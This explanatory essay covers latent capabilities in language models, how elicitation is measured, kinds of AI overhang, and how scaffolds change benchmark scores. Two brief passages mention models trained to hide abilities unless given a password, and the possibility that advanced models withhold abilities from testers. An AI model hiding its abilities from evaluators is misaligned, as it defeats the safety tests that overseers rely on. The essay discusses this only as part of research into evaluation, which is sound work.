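After five examples, the first model saves 0.9 bits on each new answer compared with guessing, and 5 × 0.9 gives 4.5 bits. The second model needs 60 examples to reach the same saving, which gives 60 × 0.9, or 54 bits. The third may memorise every training answer, but this doesn't help it answer new questions. All three would have got the same score before training, so we can't tell from a failed test whether an ability is latent or missing.

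Donoway and colleagues report the same contrast in real models doing arithmetic and reasoning, including Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion. As the researchers add examples, a model absorbs steadily fewer bits per example if training is bringing out an existing ability, but absorbs more at first if training is teaching a new one. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that uses the same measure, extends the comparison to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. Bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a single example.

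One example can help so much because it may only need to show the model what the user wants. A model could reasonably respond to "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If the model can already produce all three, one sample answer shows it which kind to give.

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers gave a model the ability themselves, so they knew it was there beforehand. They taught the model a skill in one form, such as multiplication written with the usual symbol, and then trained it on a related task. With this earlier training, the model needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the related task.

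The measure has limits, most of which Donoway and colleagues point out. It depends on the training method, so a poor method makes an ability look harder to bring out than it is. So far it covers only training on examples with correct answers. It also measures how much better a model predicts, not whether the model understands anything.

### Changing a few numbers in a model of billions

Another way to limit the information is to limit how much of the model can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, researchers began with models that had only learned to predict text. They trained a few randomly chosen parameters in each model and froze the rest. They compared the result with a copy in which every parameter could change.

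Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap in scores between the original model and the fully trained one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew. This pattern held across task formats and subjects, and across model sizes and families, including reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

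Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold only 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, which is about 70 words of English. That is far too little to contain a course in mathematics or a long list of answers. So in the cases where 100 parameters closed half the gap, most of what the model needed must already have been in the frozen part.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to correct answers. By training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, they raised its score from 76 to 91 percent.

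Training those 26 bytes took roughly 90,000 attempted solutions, from three passes through about 7,500 problems with four attempts at each. Bringing out an ability can therefore require little information but a lot of computing, and there is no way to convert one amount into the other. Anyone who calls a capability latent should say which of the two is small.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. A second comparison in the same paper, which takes its starting score from another research group, puts the untrained model at 88.2 percent instead of 76. From that starting point, most of the 15-point gain could have come from a change of setting rather than training. The 13 numbers also helped on harder tests. Across six tests, including GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 for training the whole model. Morris and colleagues also mention signs that similar problems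 appeared in the Qwen models' original training data, in which case some of the latent ability may be memory.

Imitation worked less well. When the same 13 numbers were trained on written solutions, the score reached only 83 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from a written solution has to absorb its style and wording along with its method, whereas a reward indicates only whether an answer was right. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls it too coarse to say that imitation copies and reinforcement learning discovers. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning could change only 13 numbers, which are too few to store a substantial discovery.

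A researcher can even improve a model by removing parts of it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Reasoning and Adaptation* reports that setting fewer than 0.05 percent of a model's parameters to zero matched full training in the largest models tested. This doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because the choice of which parameters to delete can add information. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.05 percent is 4 million, and a list of which 4 million to delete could hold tens of millions of bits.

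All these figures are upper limits on the effort needed to bring out an ability, since someone may later find an easier method. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide certain abilities unless the user gave a password. They then tried to bring out the abilities without the password, and recovered some by prompting but others only by further training. Anyone who had tried only prompting would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the abilities that needed training to recover.

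### Unlocking or supplying

Outside help can contain much more than a few bits of information. In *STaD* (2026), An, Kadhe and colleagues at IBM Research gave models parts of the solution and recorded how much each model needed.

One of their examples concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to add 3 and 4, subtract the result from 16 and multiply by 2 to get $18 a day. If it fails, the researchers rewrite the problem to include the fact that Janet uses 7 eggs a day. If it fails again, they add that 9 eggs are left to sell. They never reveal the last step. The number of steps they have to reveal before the model succeeds is a simple measure of how much help the model needs, with 0 for a problem it solves alone. The model still fails some problems when they reveal every step but the last.

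A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided the problems into steps and worked out the intermediate results. An and colleagues dropped any problem if the model could not consistently solve all the rewritten versions of it. They then tested six small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of problems. Without help, the small models solved 78 to 94 percent of the GSM8K problems, but only 18 to 46 percent of a set about dates and times and 25 to 46 percent of a set of difficult math problems. Help raised the scores on all three sets, with the largest gains on the two harder ones.

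This has two possible explanations. The models may have been able to do every step but needed someone to divide up the problem, in which case the whole ability was latent. Or they may have been unable to get the intermediate results, in which case the help supplied part of the solution. To test this, An and colleagues kept the help's layout but replaced the intermediate results with uninformative placeholder text. Across three models, accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 12 percent.

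An and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit of their help is different from leaking the answer. It is better evidence that the intermediate results mattered, since placeholders should have worked nearly as well if the models had needed only the layout. In about 88 percent of these cases, the model could finish the problem, but the missing results came from outside. A model that solves Janet's problem only after learning that 9 eggs are left has shown that it can multiply 9 by 2 and knows to do so, but not that it could have solved the whole problem.

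In the other 12 percent, the layout may have been enough, or the model may have benefited from different wording. The same kind of luck could have affected the main results, because An and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the model got any of its rewritten versions right.

Testing each step on its own doesn't settle where an ability lies either. On GSM8K, the models scored only 11 to 29 percent at picking numbers out of a text when this skill was tested separately, yet they solved most of the full problems, which they could hardly have done without reading the numbers. The isolated questions probably failed to bring out a skill that the models used routinely.

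### Reading a model's internal state

Some information inside a model never reaches its answers. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for information about what a request requires. They sorted requests by whether each one needs facts from outside the model, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. Asking which chemical element has the symbol Fe involves none of these, while asking a model to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest involves all three.

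A model computes thousands of intermediate numbers from a request before it produces the first word of its reply. Choo and colleagues trained probes on these numbers. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and gives a yes or a no. After training on 1,600 labelled requests, the probes got all three properties right for between 92.5 and 94.8 percent of 920 new requests, compared with 12.5 percent expected from guessing. The same models did much worse when they were shown four examples and asked to classify the requests in words.

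The probes picked up more than telling words. On 220 requests with misleading wording, they beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points. One of these requests describes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that someone must check an inventory, but the request already gives the number.

This is good evidence that the information was inside the models, because a probe does too little calculation to work out such distinctions from scratch. The comparison with the models' own answers is less fair, because the probes learned from 1,600 examples and the models saw only four. Four examples are hardly enough to convey the researchers' conventions, such as counting "find a hotel" as changing nothing even if the user plans to book a room. A fairer test would train the models to answer in words, using the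 same 1,600 examples. If the gap then closed, it had mostly been due to the models' unfamiliarity with the categories.

Choo and colleagues limit their claim to this way of testing. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and turned off thinking mode in one, Qwen 3, which might have answered better with it on. Recognising what a request requires is also a much weaker ability than being able to carry it out, since a model may correctly represent that a bill has to be paid and still be unable to pay it.

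### Four hard cases

A latent capability can't be defined only by how little it takes to make a model succeed at a task. Suppose a model gets 4,817 × 6,293 wrong, and an engineer connects it to a calculator. It now gives the correct answer, 30,313,381, and will do as well on any other multiplication. Connecting the calculator took very little information, but it would be odd to say that the model had a latent ability to multiply, since the calculator does the multiplying.

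Giving the same help to a much weaker model can show what the help contributed. If a model only has to copy two numbers into a calculator, the weaker one will probably succeed too. If the task is a story problem in which the model must work out what to multiply, the weaker model may fail with the same calculator. The stronger model's success then shows a latent ability to solve such problems with a calculator, which is a real ability and often the one that matters in practice. So an ability is latent in a model only if the help takes little effort to provide and more than a few models would still fail with it.

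What a worked solution reveals about a model's capability depends on which problem it solves. A model given the full solution to the problem it has been asked only has to copy the last line. Harding and Sharadin's test would detect this, because if the researchers changed a number in the question but left the solution as it was, a model that was copying would give the old answer. If the solution is to a different problem and the model then solves a hundred new ones of the same type, copying cannot explain its success. The example has probably shown the model which of its existing methods to use, but it could also have taught the model a short new method. Researchers can check by giving the same example to models that are known to lack the background for it.

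One hundred training examples can also have very different effects. If they are a hundred names with phone numbers, the model may learn them all and still be unable to give anyone else's number. The training added those facts and did not bring out an existing ability to find other numbers. If they are a hundred solved algebra problems, and the model's score on a thousand new ones rises from 20 to 80 percent, the model must already have had most of the algebra, because a hundred examples are very few to learn it from. The examples may also have just taught the model to write its answers in the form that the grading program accepts. In that case, the model could already solve the problems, and the original score was too low.

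Training on more examples doesn't always bring out more of a model's knowledge. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five Llama models to answer factual questions from memory and found that models trained on 1,920 examples could do up to 14 percent worse than models trained on fewer. Training can evidently hide knowledge as well as reveal it, so a model that still fails after a lot of training may have had the ability at the start.

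The last case is an ice-age child raised by a modern family on its farm. A child born within the last 60,000 years would very probably grow up able to run the farm. But that would take about fifteen years of living with people who already knew how, which is about as much help as anyone could get. The child would learn how to farm from the family, using an ability to learn that it already had. A young chimpanzee on the same farm would not learn to run it. A child born today needs the same upbringing, so the experiment would show that the ice-age child could learn as well as a modern one, not that it had a latent ability to farm.

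An untrained language model is in a similar position. Its parameters are random numbers, but with enough text and computing power, developers could train it to translate French or write software. Hardly anyone would call those latent capabilities of the untrained model, even though it would acquire them under some conditions.

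## What an overhang is and how it is released

Latent abilities matter most when many of them could come into use at once. AI researchers call a stock of unused potential an overhang if people could release it quickly once a missing piece arrives. But they use the word for different kinds of potential. One researcher who asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant got different answers. Most uses fall into four groups.

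| Kind of overhang | What is in stock | What is missing | What would release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Computers that could run many powerful AI systems | Software for such a system | Somebody develops the software |
| Compute | Chips and money for much larger training runs | Permission, or a decision to go ahead | A cap or pause ends, or developers get round it |
| Elicitation | Trained models that could do more than they do now | Better prompts, tools, scaffolds or light further training | Engineers work out how to provide them |
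| Adoption | AI products that can do more than most people ask of them | Skills, habits and reorganised work | People and organisations change how they work |

Some of these stocks can come into use much faster than others. A data centre can load a new model in hours, while a hospital may need years to reorganise its work around one.

### Computers waiting for software

*Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a world that already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software for the first one. The developer could then run a huge number of copies almost immediately. If the software arrived while the computers to run it were still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a while.

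Running a copy of a model takes far less hardware than training the model. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI probably trained its GPT-4 model on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. On those rough figures, the training chips could run 1,250 copies. The reader added that a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the hardware used to train it could run three times as many copies. According to a reply at AI Impacts, nobody may have an ability before a training run, yet afterward anyone with the model's files can use it on a large scale.

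In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, Jason Li estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, largely because newer chips are better at it.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models. Agents don't stop for nights or weekends, so this would match the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million people in knowledge work. (The comparison covers only hours, and the quality of agents' work varies.)

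Little of this hardware is likely to sit idle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, even if supply started at five times demand, demand would catch up in about 18 months. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, and Li and Bye think a glut of agents is still possible.

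A hardware overhang can still exist when chips are busy, because the definition only requires that their owners can switch them to a new system. Any improvement, small or large, could then reach millions of copies quickly, so how much changes overnight depends on how much better the new model is. If models improve in small steps, each step makes only a small difference.

### What would happen after a pause in training

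A compute overhang concerns the computing power used to train AI systems rather than to run them. AI Impacts defines it as how much more capable leading developers could quickly make their systems, mainly through larger training runs, if they wanted to and were allowed to.

The idea comes up most often in arguments about pausing AI. Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for two years, but chip makers carry on as before. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the largest affordable training run grew at that pace, then after two years developers could afford a run 2.5 × 2.5, or about six, times as large as the cap allowed.

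Developers might not be able to make good use of it. In the two simple cases AI Impacts describes, they either catch up at once with where they would have been without the cap, or start growing again at the old rate and stay two years behind. The truth is probably in between. Developers learn from each training run, so a very large one would go better after a moderately large one. Better models also bring in revenue and help with research, and a pause would reduce both.

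The cap would also have to end suddenly. It might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might drop it out of fear that a rival country was getting ahead. If the government raised the cap a little each year, little unused potential would build up.

A developer can also find more computing power without a pause. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top developers, so a developer with enough money could take over some of it and expand faster than chip makers can produce chips. OpenAI has been increasing its share this way. Its computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025.

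*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people who bring up a compute overhang may be making quite different arguments. Some think a pause would do more harm than good, because a sudden jump afterwards would be so dangerous. Others think only that a pause would help less than it seems to. The weaker claim requires only that progress catches up somewhat after the pause, while the stronger one requires it to catch up a lot and also needs a reason why fast progress later is worse than steady progress now.

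### The search for overhangs in other technologies

If pauses generally lead to jumps, there should be examples in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. The researcher found no clear case of steady progress, then a pause caused by something external, such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because the technology's inputs had kept improving.

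The closest case was the land speed record. Drivers stopped breaking it in 1939, when industry turned to the Second World War, and made little progress until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed. The record also had little economic value, and someone might have built a jet car sooner if more money had been at stake.

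Fibre-optic cables look more like an overhang on a graph. Their capacity grew steadily, stalled and then rose sharply back to the old trend. The technology itself caused the pause, because most new generations of cable needed one major change, while the fourth needed three at the same time. AI Impacts leaves this case out because it isn't very informative about government pauses. It is still a good example of accumulated partial progress that became useful only when the last piece was ready.

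Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, might have produced an overhang too, because industrial methods improved greatly during those years. Data on production costs are missing, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper. A follow-up to the forum version, also called *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, considers the growth of the US Navy between the world wars as another partial case. This growth resembles an overhang, but other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern, and the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

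AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers move elsewhere while it lasts. A ban can also slow progress in the inputs to the banned technology. AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips, so a long pause in AI would probably leave chip makers with less money to improve them. Fast cars, by contrast, had no effect on the market for jet engines.

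Few of the several hundred graphs may be able to test the idea, because a test requires a technology that was paused from outside while its inputs kept improving. A comment at AI Impacts also suggests that AI is unusual. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. The search is therefore a good reason not to assume that a jump would follow a pause, but only weak evidence against one.

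### Do current models have abilities that nobody has brought out?

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, scaffolds or light further training to bring out what a trained model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given setting and its score with the best known elicitation. An elicitation overhang exists if better methods would quickly reveal much more capability.

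In a 2025 online debate, one writer argued that current models have a large overhang of this kind because companies rush to train the next model before they have learned what the last one can do. When OpenAI released GPT-3, hardly anyone knew about most of the abilities that people later found by spending years trying prompts, building scaffolds and studying the model's internals. The writer worried most about safety rules that take effect when tests show that a model has reached some threshold of dangerous ability. If testers bring out only part of what a model can do, it may already be well past the threshold when a test first shows that it has reached it.

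Sceptics replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because developers now use far more reinforcement learning, which brings out a model's abilities on the kinds of task it is trained for. One sceptic used this to put a rough upper limit on the remaining overhang. Models may do worse than they could on messy work with no clear right answer. If enough effort could bring that work up to the level of the tasks they trained on, the overhang would be at most about the current difference in performance between the two. The same sceptic guessed that using much more computing on each answer might be worth another 6 to 12 months of progress, at a far higher price.

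Another sceptic asked for one useful task that current models could do but that nobody was getting them to do. In this person's experience, models failed on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because they were not clever enough, and a scaffold could give only limited help. The writer named methods instead of a task, and argued that in three years people would know how to get much more out of models, just as they had learned a lot in the previous three. That prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the overhang now. The sceptic also had a good point that someone has to work out the detailed instructions in a prompt written for one task, so some of the success may belong to that person rather than the model.

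The participants also disagreed about why agents were good at coding but made silly mistakes when running a small shop or using a web browser. One explanation is that companies had put far more work into coding scaffolds, because they sell them. Anthropic thought that many of its shopkeeping agent's mistakes came from a lack of scaffolding. The other explanation is that models were worse at using a screen. Both are probably true, and giving a shopkeeping agent as much engineering work as a coding agent gets would help separate their effects.

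Reasoning models are the best evidence that an overhang existed in the past. Further training made existing kinds of model much better at difficult problems, and one of the more sceptical participants took this as a sign that earlier training had left a lot of ability unused. But the improvement took a lot of further training, so some of it may have been new ability.

One participant suggested a better test: whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's models with every method now known. If they could, the older models had a large overhang. If they fell far short, most of the progress came from the new models. Even this test would miss abilities that today's methods cannot bring out. Another participant warned that these methods may gradually stop working on more advanced models, perhaps because the models withhold some of their abilities, in which case the sceptics'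 limit would be too low.

### When the next model arrives before the scaffold is ready

One participant in the debate thought that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had gained less from its hard work on scaffolds than from waiting six months for better models. If that is common, engineers may often leave a model's abilities unused because a replacement is coming soon. This is the rate condition that Richerson and colleagues applied to ice-age farming, under which good conditions must last longer than it takes to develop the practice they allow.

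Suppose a new AI model solves 50 percent of a set of office tasks with an ordinary scaffold and 70 percent with one designed for it, but engineers need four months to build the better scaffold. For simplicity, assume every later model also gains 20 percentage points from its own scaffold.

If the developer replaces the model every twelve months, engineers close the gap after four months and it stays closed for the other eight. If the developer replaces it every three months, engineers finish each scaffold a month after the next model has come out, so the newest model never has its own scaffold and the 20-point gap never closes. In general, if a scaffold takes b months to build and a new model arrives every m months, the gap is open for b/m of the time, or all of the time if b is at least m.

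| Invented case | Time to build or adapt a scaffold | Time between models | Share of time the gap is open | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow replacement | 4 months | 12 months | 33% | 6.7 points |
| Fast replacement | 4 months | 3 months | 100% | 20 points |
| Fast replacement, most of the scaffold carries over | 1 month | 3 months | 33% | 6.7 points |
| Fast replacement, AI builds the scaffold | 1 week | 3 months | 8% | 1.7 points |
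| AI speeds up scaffolds and models tenfold | 12 days | 9 days | 100% | 20 points |

If engineers can reuse three-quarters of the work on their first scaffold, they need only a month to adapt it to each new model. They then do as well with a new model every three months as they would with a new model once a year if they started from scratch each time. Tools for searching files or running code probably carry over well, but instructions that correct one model's faults may not, and could even make a better model perform worse.

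AI that writes scaffolds would help even more, but only if new models did not also arrive faster. In the last row, AI makes both kinds of work ten times as fast, and engineers are as far behind as ever. So we need to know whether AI speeds up scaffold building more than it speeds up the arrival of new models.

If developers replaced models quickly, researchers would see the newest model score 50 percent and not know it could reach 70, because the scaffold it needed would not exist yet. By the time they finished the scaffold and could measure the gap, the developer would have already replaced the model. The elicitation gap that researchers can measure is therefore always a lower bound on the true gap.

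The table leaves out the option of keeping the old model. If the next model scores 58 percent with an ordinary scaffold, the old one still does better with its own scaffold, at 70 percent. A company might sensibly keep using the old model for a while, and the scaffold would then have been worth building. The developer might also train the next model to do what the scaffold did, which would close the gap without a new scaffold.

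A pause in training would increase one overhang, because more chips would be available for the next large training run, but it would reduce another by giving engineers time to build better scaffolds for existing models. AI could therefore become noticeably more capable during a pause, even if every developer obeyed it.

### OpenAI's capability overhang

In January 2026 OpenAI began to use "capability overhang" mainly for the adoption kind. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical user does with them. To estimate the gap, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working through a problem, before it answers.

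OpenAI found that among people on the same $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. Heavy users used almost three times as much per message, so they probably also sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber. Leading countries used three times as much per person as lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. Among people who used ChatGPT every month through an employer's paid account, 19 percent had never used its data analysis and 14 percent had never used reasoning.

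*OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology site heise online, objects that none of this shows how productive anyone is. Some of the 19 percent may have no data to analyse. People in countries with low figures may use other companies' models, and OpenAI cannot see that use. OpenAI also earns more when people use its products more, so it has an interest in finding that they use them too little.

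The sevenfold figure also doesn't directly measure the overhang, because it compares users with each other rather than comparing use with ability. It would stay at seven if everyone doubled their use, which would shrink the gap between use and ability, or if OpenAI released a far better model and nobody changed their habits, which would widen it. Almost any product has some customers who use it several times as much as the typical customer, including products that everyone already uses as much as they need.

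OpenAI's definition of the overhang changed within four days. On 18 January, *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compared what AI can do with the value that people get from it. On 21 January, when OpenAI released its report, *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) described a gap between those who take advantage of AI tools and everybody else. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the OpenAI programme that offers partnerships to governments. Of the three definitions, his is the only one that the sevenfold figure measures directly.

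OpenAI has some evidence of value from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would probably both use more features and save more time, so the survey doesn't show how much others would gain by copying them. OpenAI admits that reasoning tokens are an imperfect measure, but thinks they understate the overhang because the figures leave out its most advanced users.

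The adoption gap may still be real, since many people could probably save time with features they have never tried. It may be closing in some respects. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. But AI has also become more capable, so the gap could have widened even if people use it much more.

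### How fast organisations can change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also think that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. On this view, the adoption gap is large because people and organisations are slow to adapt.

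Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Suppose, for illustration, that discovery takes three years and testing takes seven. Even if AI made discovery instant, a new drug would still take seven years. Using seven times as many reasoning tokens would not shorten the trials.

Kapoor and colleagues think the next step is to ask whether the trials could be faster, perhaps by doing more of the testing on computers. OpenAI also accepts that access to AI is not enough and that people need the ability and incentive to use it in real work. The disagreement is largely about what this requires. OpenAI mostly proposes training, wider access and partnerships with governments. These may help an office worker who has never tried data analysis, but they would do much less for a drug company waiting for trial results.

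Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, test scores may make AI's unused ability look larger than it is. A manager who tries an agent on a messy project and gives up may have judged the agent's ability correctly.

### Electric motors and tractors

OpenAI compares AI to electricity. An earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, makes the same comparison and counts electricity as a transformative technology that was still "normal". The history of electric factories is therefore a useful check on both the idea of an adoption overhang and the AI Impacts search.

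In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts along the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Managers had to place machines near the shafts, even if that meant moving the work back and forth across the building. When factories first adopted electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts. They gained much more later by giving each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in a new single-storey building.

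American factories took decades to switch to electric power. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines. They supplied more than half by about 1920, and factory productivity rose quickly over the next decade. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when people were wondering why computers had not yet raised productivity.

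Electric factories fit the description of an adoption overhang, except that the change was slow. Motors and power stations were available, but factories lacked suitable buildings and knowledge of how to organise the work. A single factory may have improved suddenly when its owner rebuilt it, but owners rebuilt at different times, so the country changed over decades. Motors and power supplies also improved during those decades, so part of the potential did not yet exist in 1882.

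The case does not contradict the AI Impacts search, because nothing outside the industry stopped progress in electric power and then let it start again. But the search reveals little about adoption, since its graphs mostly tracked the price or quality of a technology. A graph of electricity prices would not have shown that factory owners were still using electricity badly.

The size of an adoption overhang is also hard to estimate in advance. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. Light bulbs raised productivity until everyone had them, then the growth faded. The dynamo's effect lasted longer because it led people to invent other products and ways of working. If AI is like the light bulb, the overhang is a fixed amount that people can use up, but if it is like the dynamo, people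 will keep finding new uses as they adopt it, and nobody can yet say how large the overhang is.

Slow adoption may also mean that the technology isn't ready. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) said that farmers in the wheat-growing Great Plains states began using tractors in the 1920s, but that tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Drawing on research by Daniel Gross of Harvard Business School, Rinehart explained that early tractors suited only a narrow range of jobs, for which farmers already had the right equipment, and that they spread widely only after manufacturers made them more versatile. A survey in 1925 would have found that most corn farmers did not use a tractor, but it would have been wrong to conclude that they only needed training.

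## How much tools and scaffolds unlock

Engineers can often get more out of an AI model by improving its scaffold, without changing the model itself. Manufacturers, by contrast, had to redesign the tractor before it suited most farms. In comparisons from 2026, changing only the scaffold moved scores by between almost nothing and about 80 percentage points. The size of the difference depends largely on what the worse scaffold failed to do.

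### What a scaffold changes

A model keeps no memory from one request to the next, so its only information about a job in progress is the text the scaffold includes in each request. A long job eventually produces more text than the model can process at once, and the scaffold must then drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. If it drops text in which the model worked something out, the model has to do that work again.

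The scaffold also determines what the model can use, such as a search engine, a folder of files or a computer that runs code. The model can discover its mistakes through the same tools. If its code crashes, it can use the error message to correct the faulty line, but it has to guess what went wrong if the scaffold returns nothing.

Scaffolds limit the minutes, steps or dollars a model may use, and some also run several attempts and combine the results. The success rate can depend heavily on how they are combined. Suppose a model solves a problem on 40 percent of its attempts, independently each time. If the scaffold runs three attempts and can reliably recognise a right answer, it succeeds 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³). If it instead takes a majority vote, and the wrong attempts all produce the same answer, it succeeds 35 percent of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

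An invented task can show how two common scaffolds work. A user attaches a museum's purchase records and asks how many francs it spent on paintings in the year the Eiffel Tower opened. The reply must be a bare number. One of the file's two sheets lists 4,200 francs of paintings bought that year and the other lists 1,300, so the right answer is 5500.

The simplest scaffold is a loop called ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model writes a brief thought and a request to look up the Eiffel Tower. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, 1889, to the conversation. The model writes code to add up the prices from 1889, but the code crashes because someone typed the prices as text. The scaffold returns the error, the model fixes the code, and the total comes to 4,200. The model submits that total without having looked at the second sheet, and no step in the loop required it to check.

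A planner-actor-rater scaffold has the same model play three roles, each with its own instructions. The planner has no tools and writes a list of steps: find the year, check every sheet in the file, add up the prices, reply with a number only. The actor carries them out and submits "5500 francs". The rater compares this answer with the question and rejects it because of the extra word. The planner revises the list, the actor submits "5500", and the rater accepts it.

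The planner happened to account for the other sheet, but a model in a ReAct loop could have done so too. The rater doesn't have the right answer either. If the actor had submitted 4200, the rater might well have accepted it, because it is the same model and could easily miss the same thing.

### Three scaffolds and five models

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, independent researcher Starace (2026) compared these two scaffolds and a third, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh start, with no review of the result. GAIA is a set of 466 questions for general assistants. Answering them may require searching the web, reading files and combining several facts. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, and published predictions before running any tests.

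Five models tried each of 139 questions three times with each of three scaffolds, for a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished. The table gives the percentage of right answers on the harder questions (Level 2), leaving out runs affected by a software fault. The last two columns give the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner, then executor | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
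|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus on Level 2. Opus appears far behind GPT-5.5 in the ReAct column but slightly ahead in the next column.

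More structure did not always help. On Level 1, Haiku's score fell from 46 percent with ReAct to 23 percent when it had to plan before acting. Starace had also predicted that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents. It did not, though only 16 questions had attachments.

Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. The three Claude models follow that pattern on Level 1, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from weakest to strongest, but not on Level 2, where Opus has the largest gap. Starace suggests that a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or that Opus may already have been so close to its limit on the easy questions that no scaffold could make much difference.

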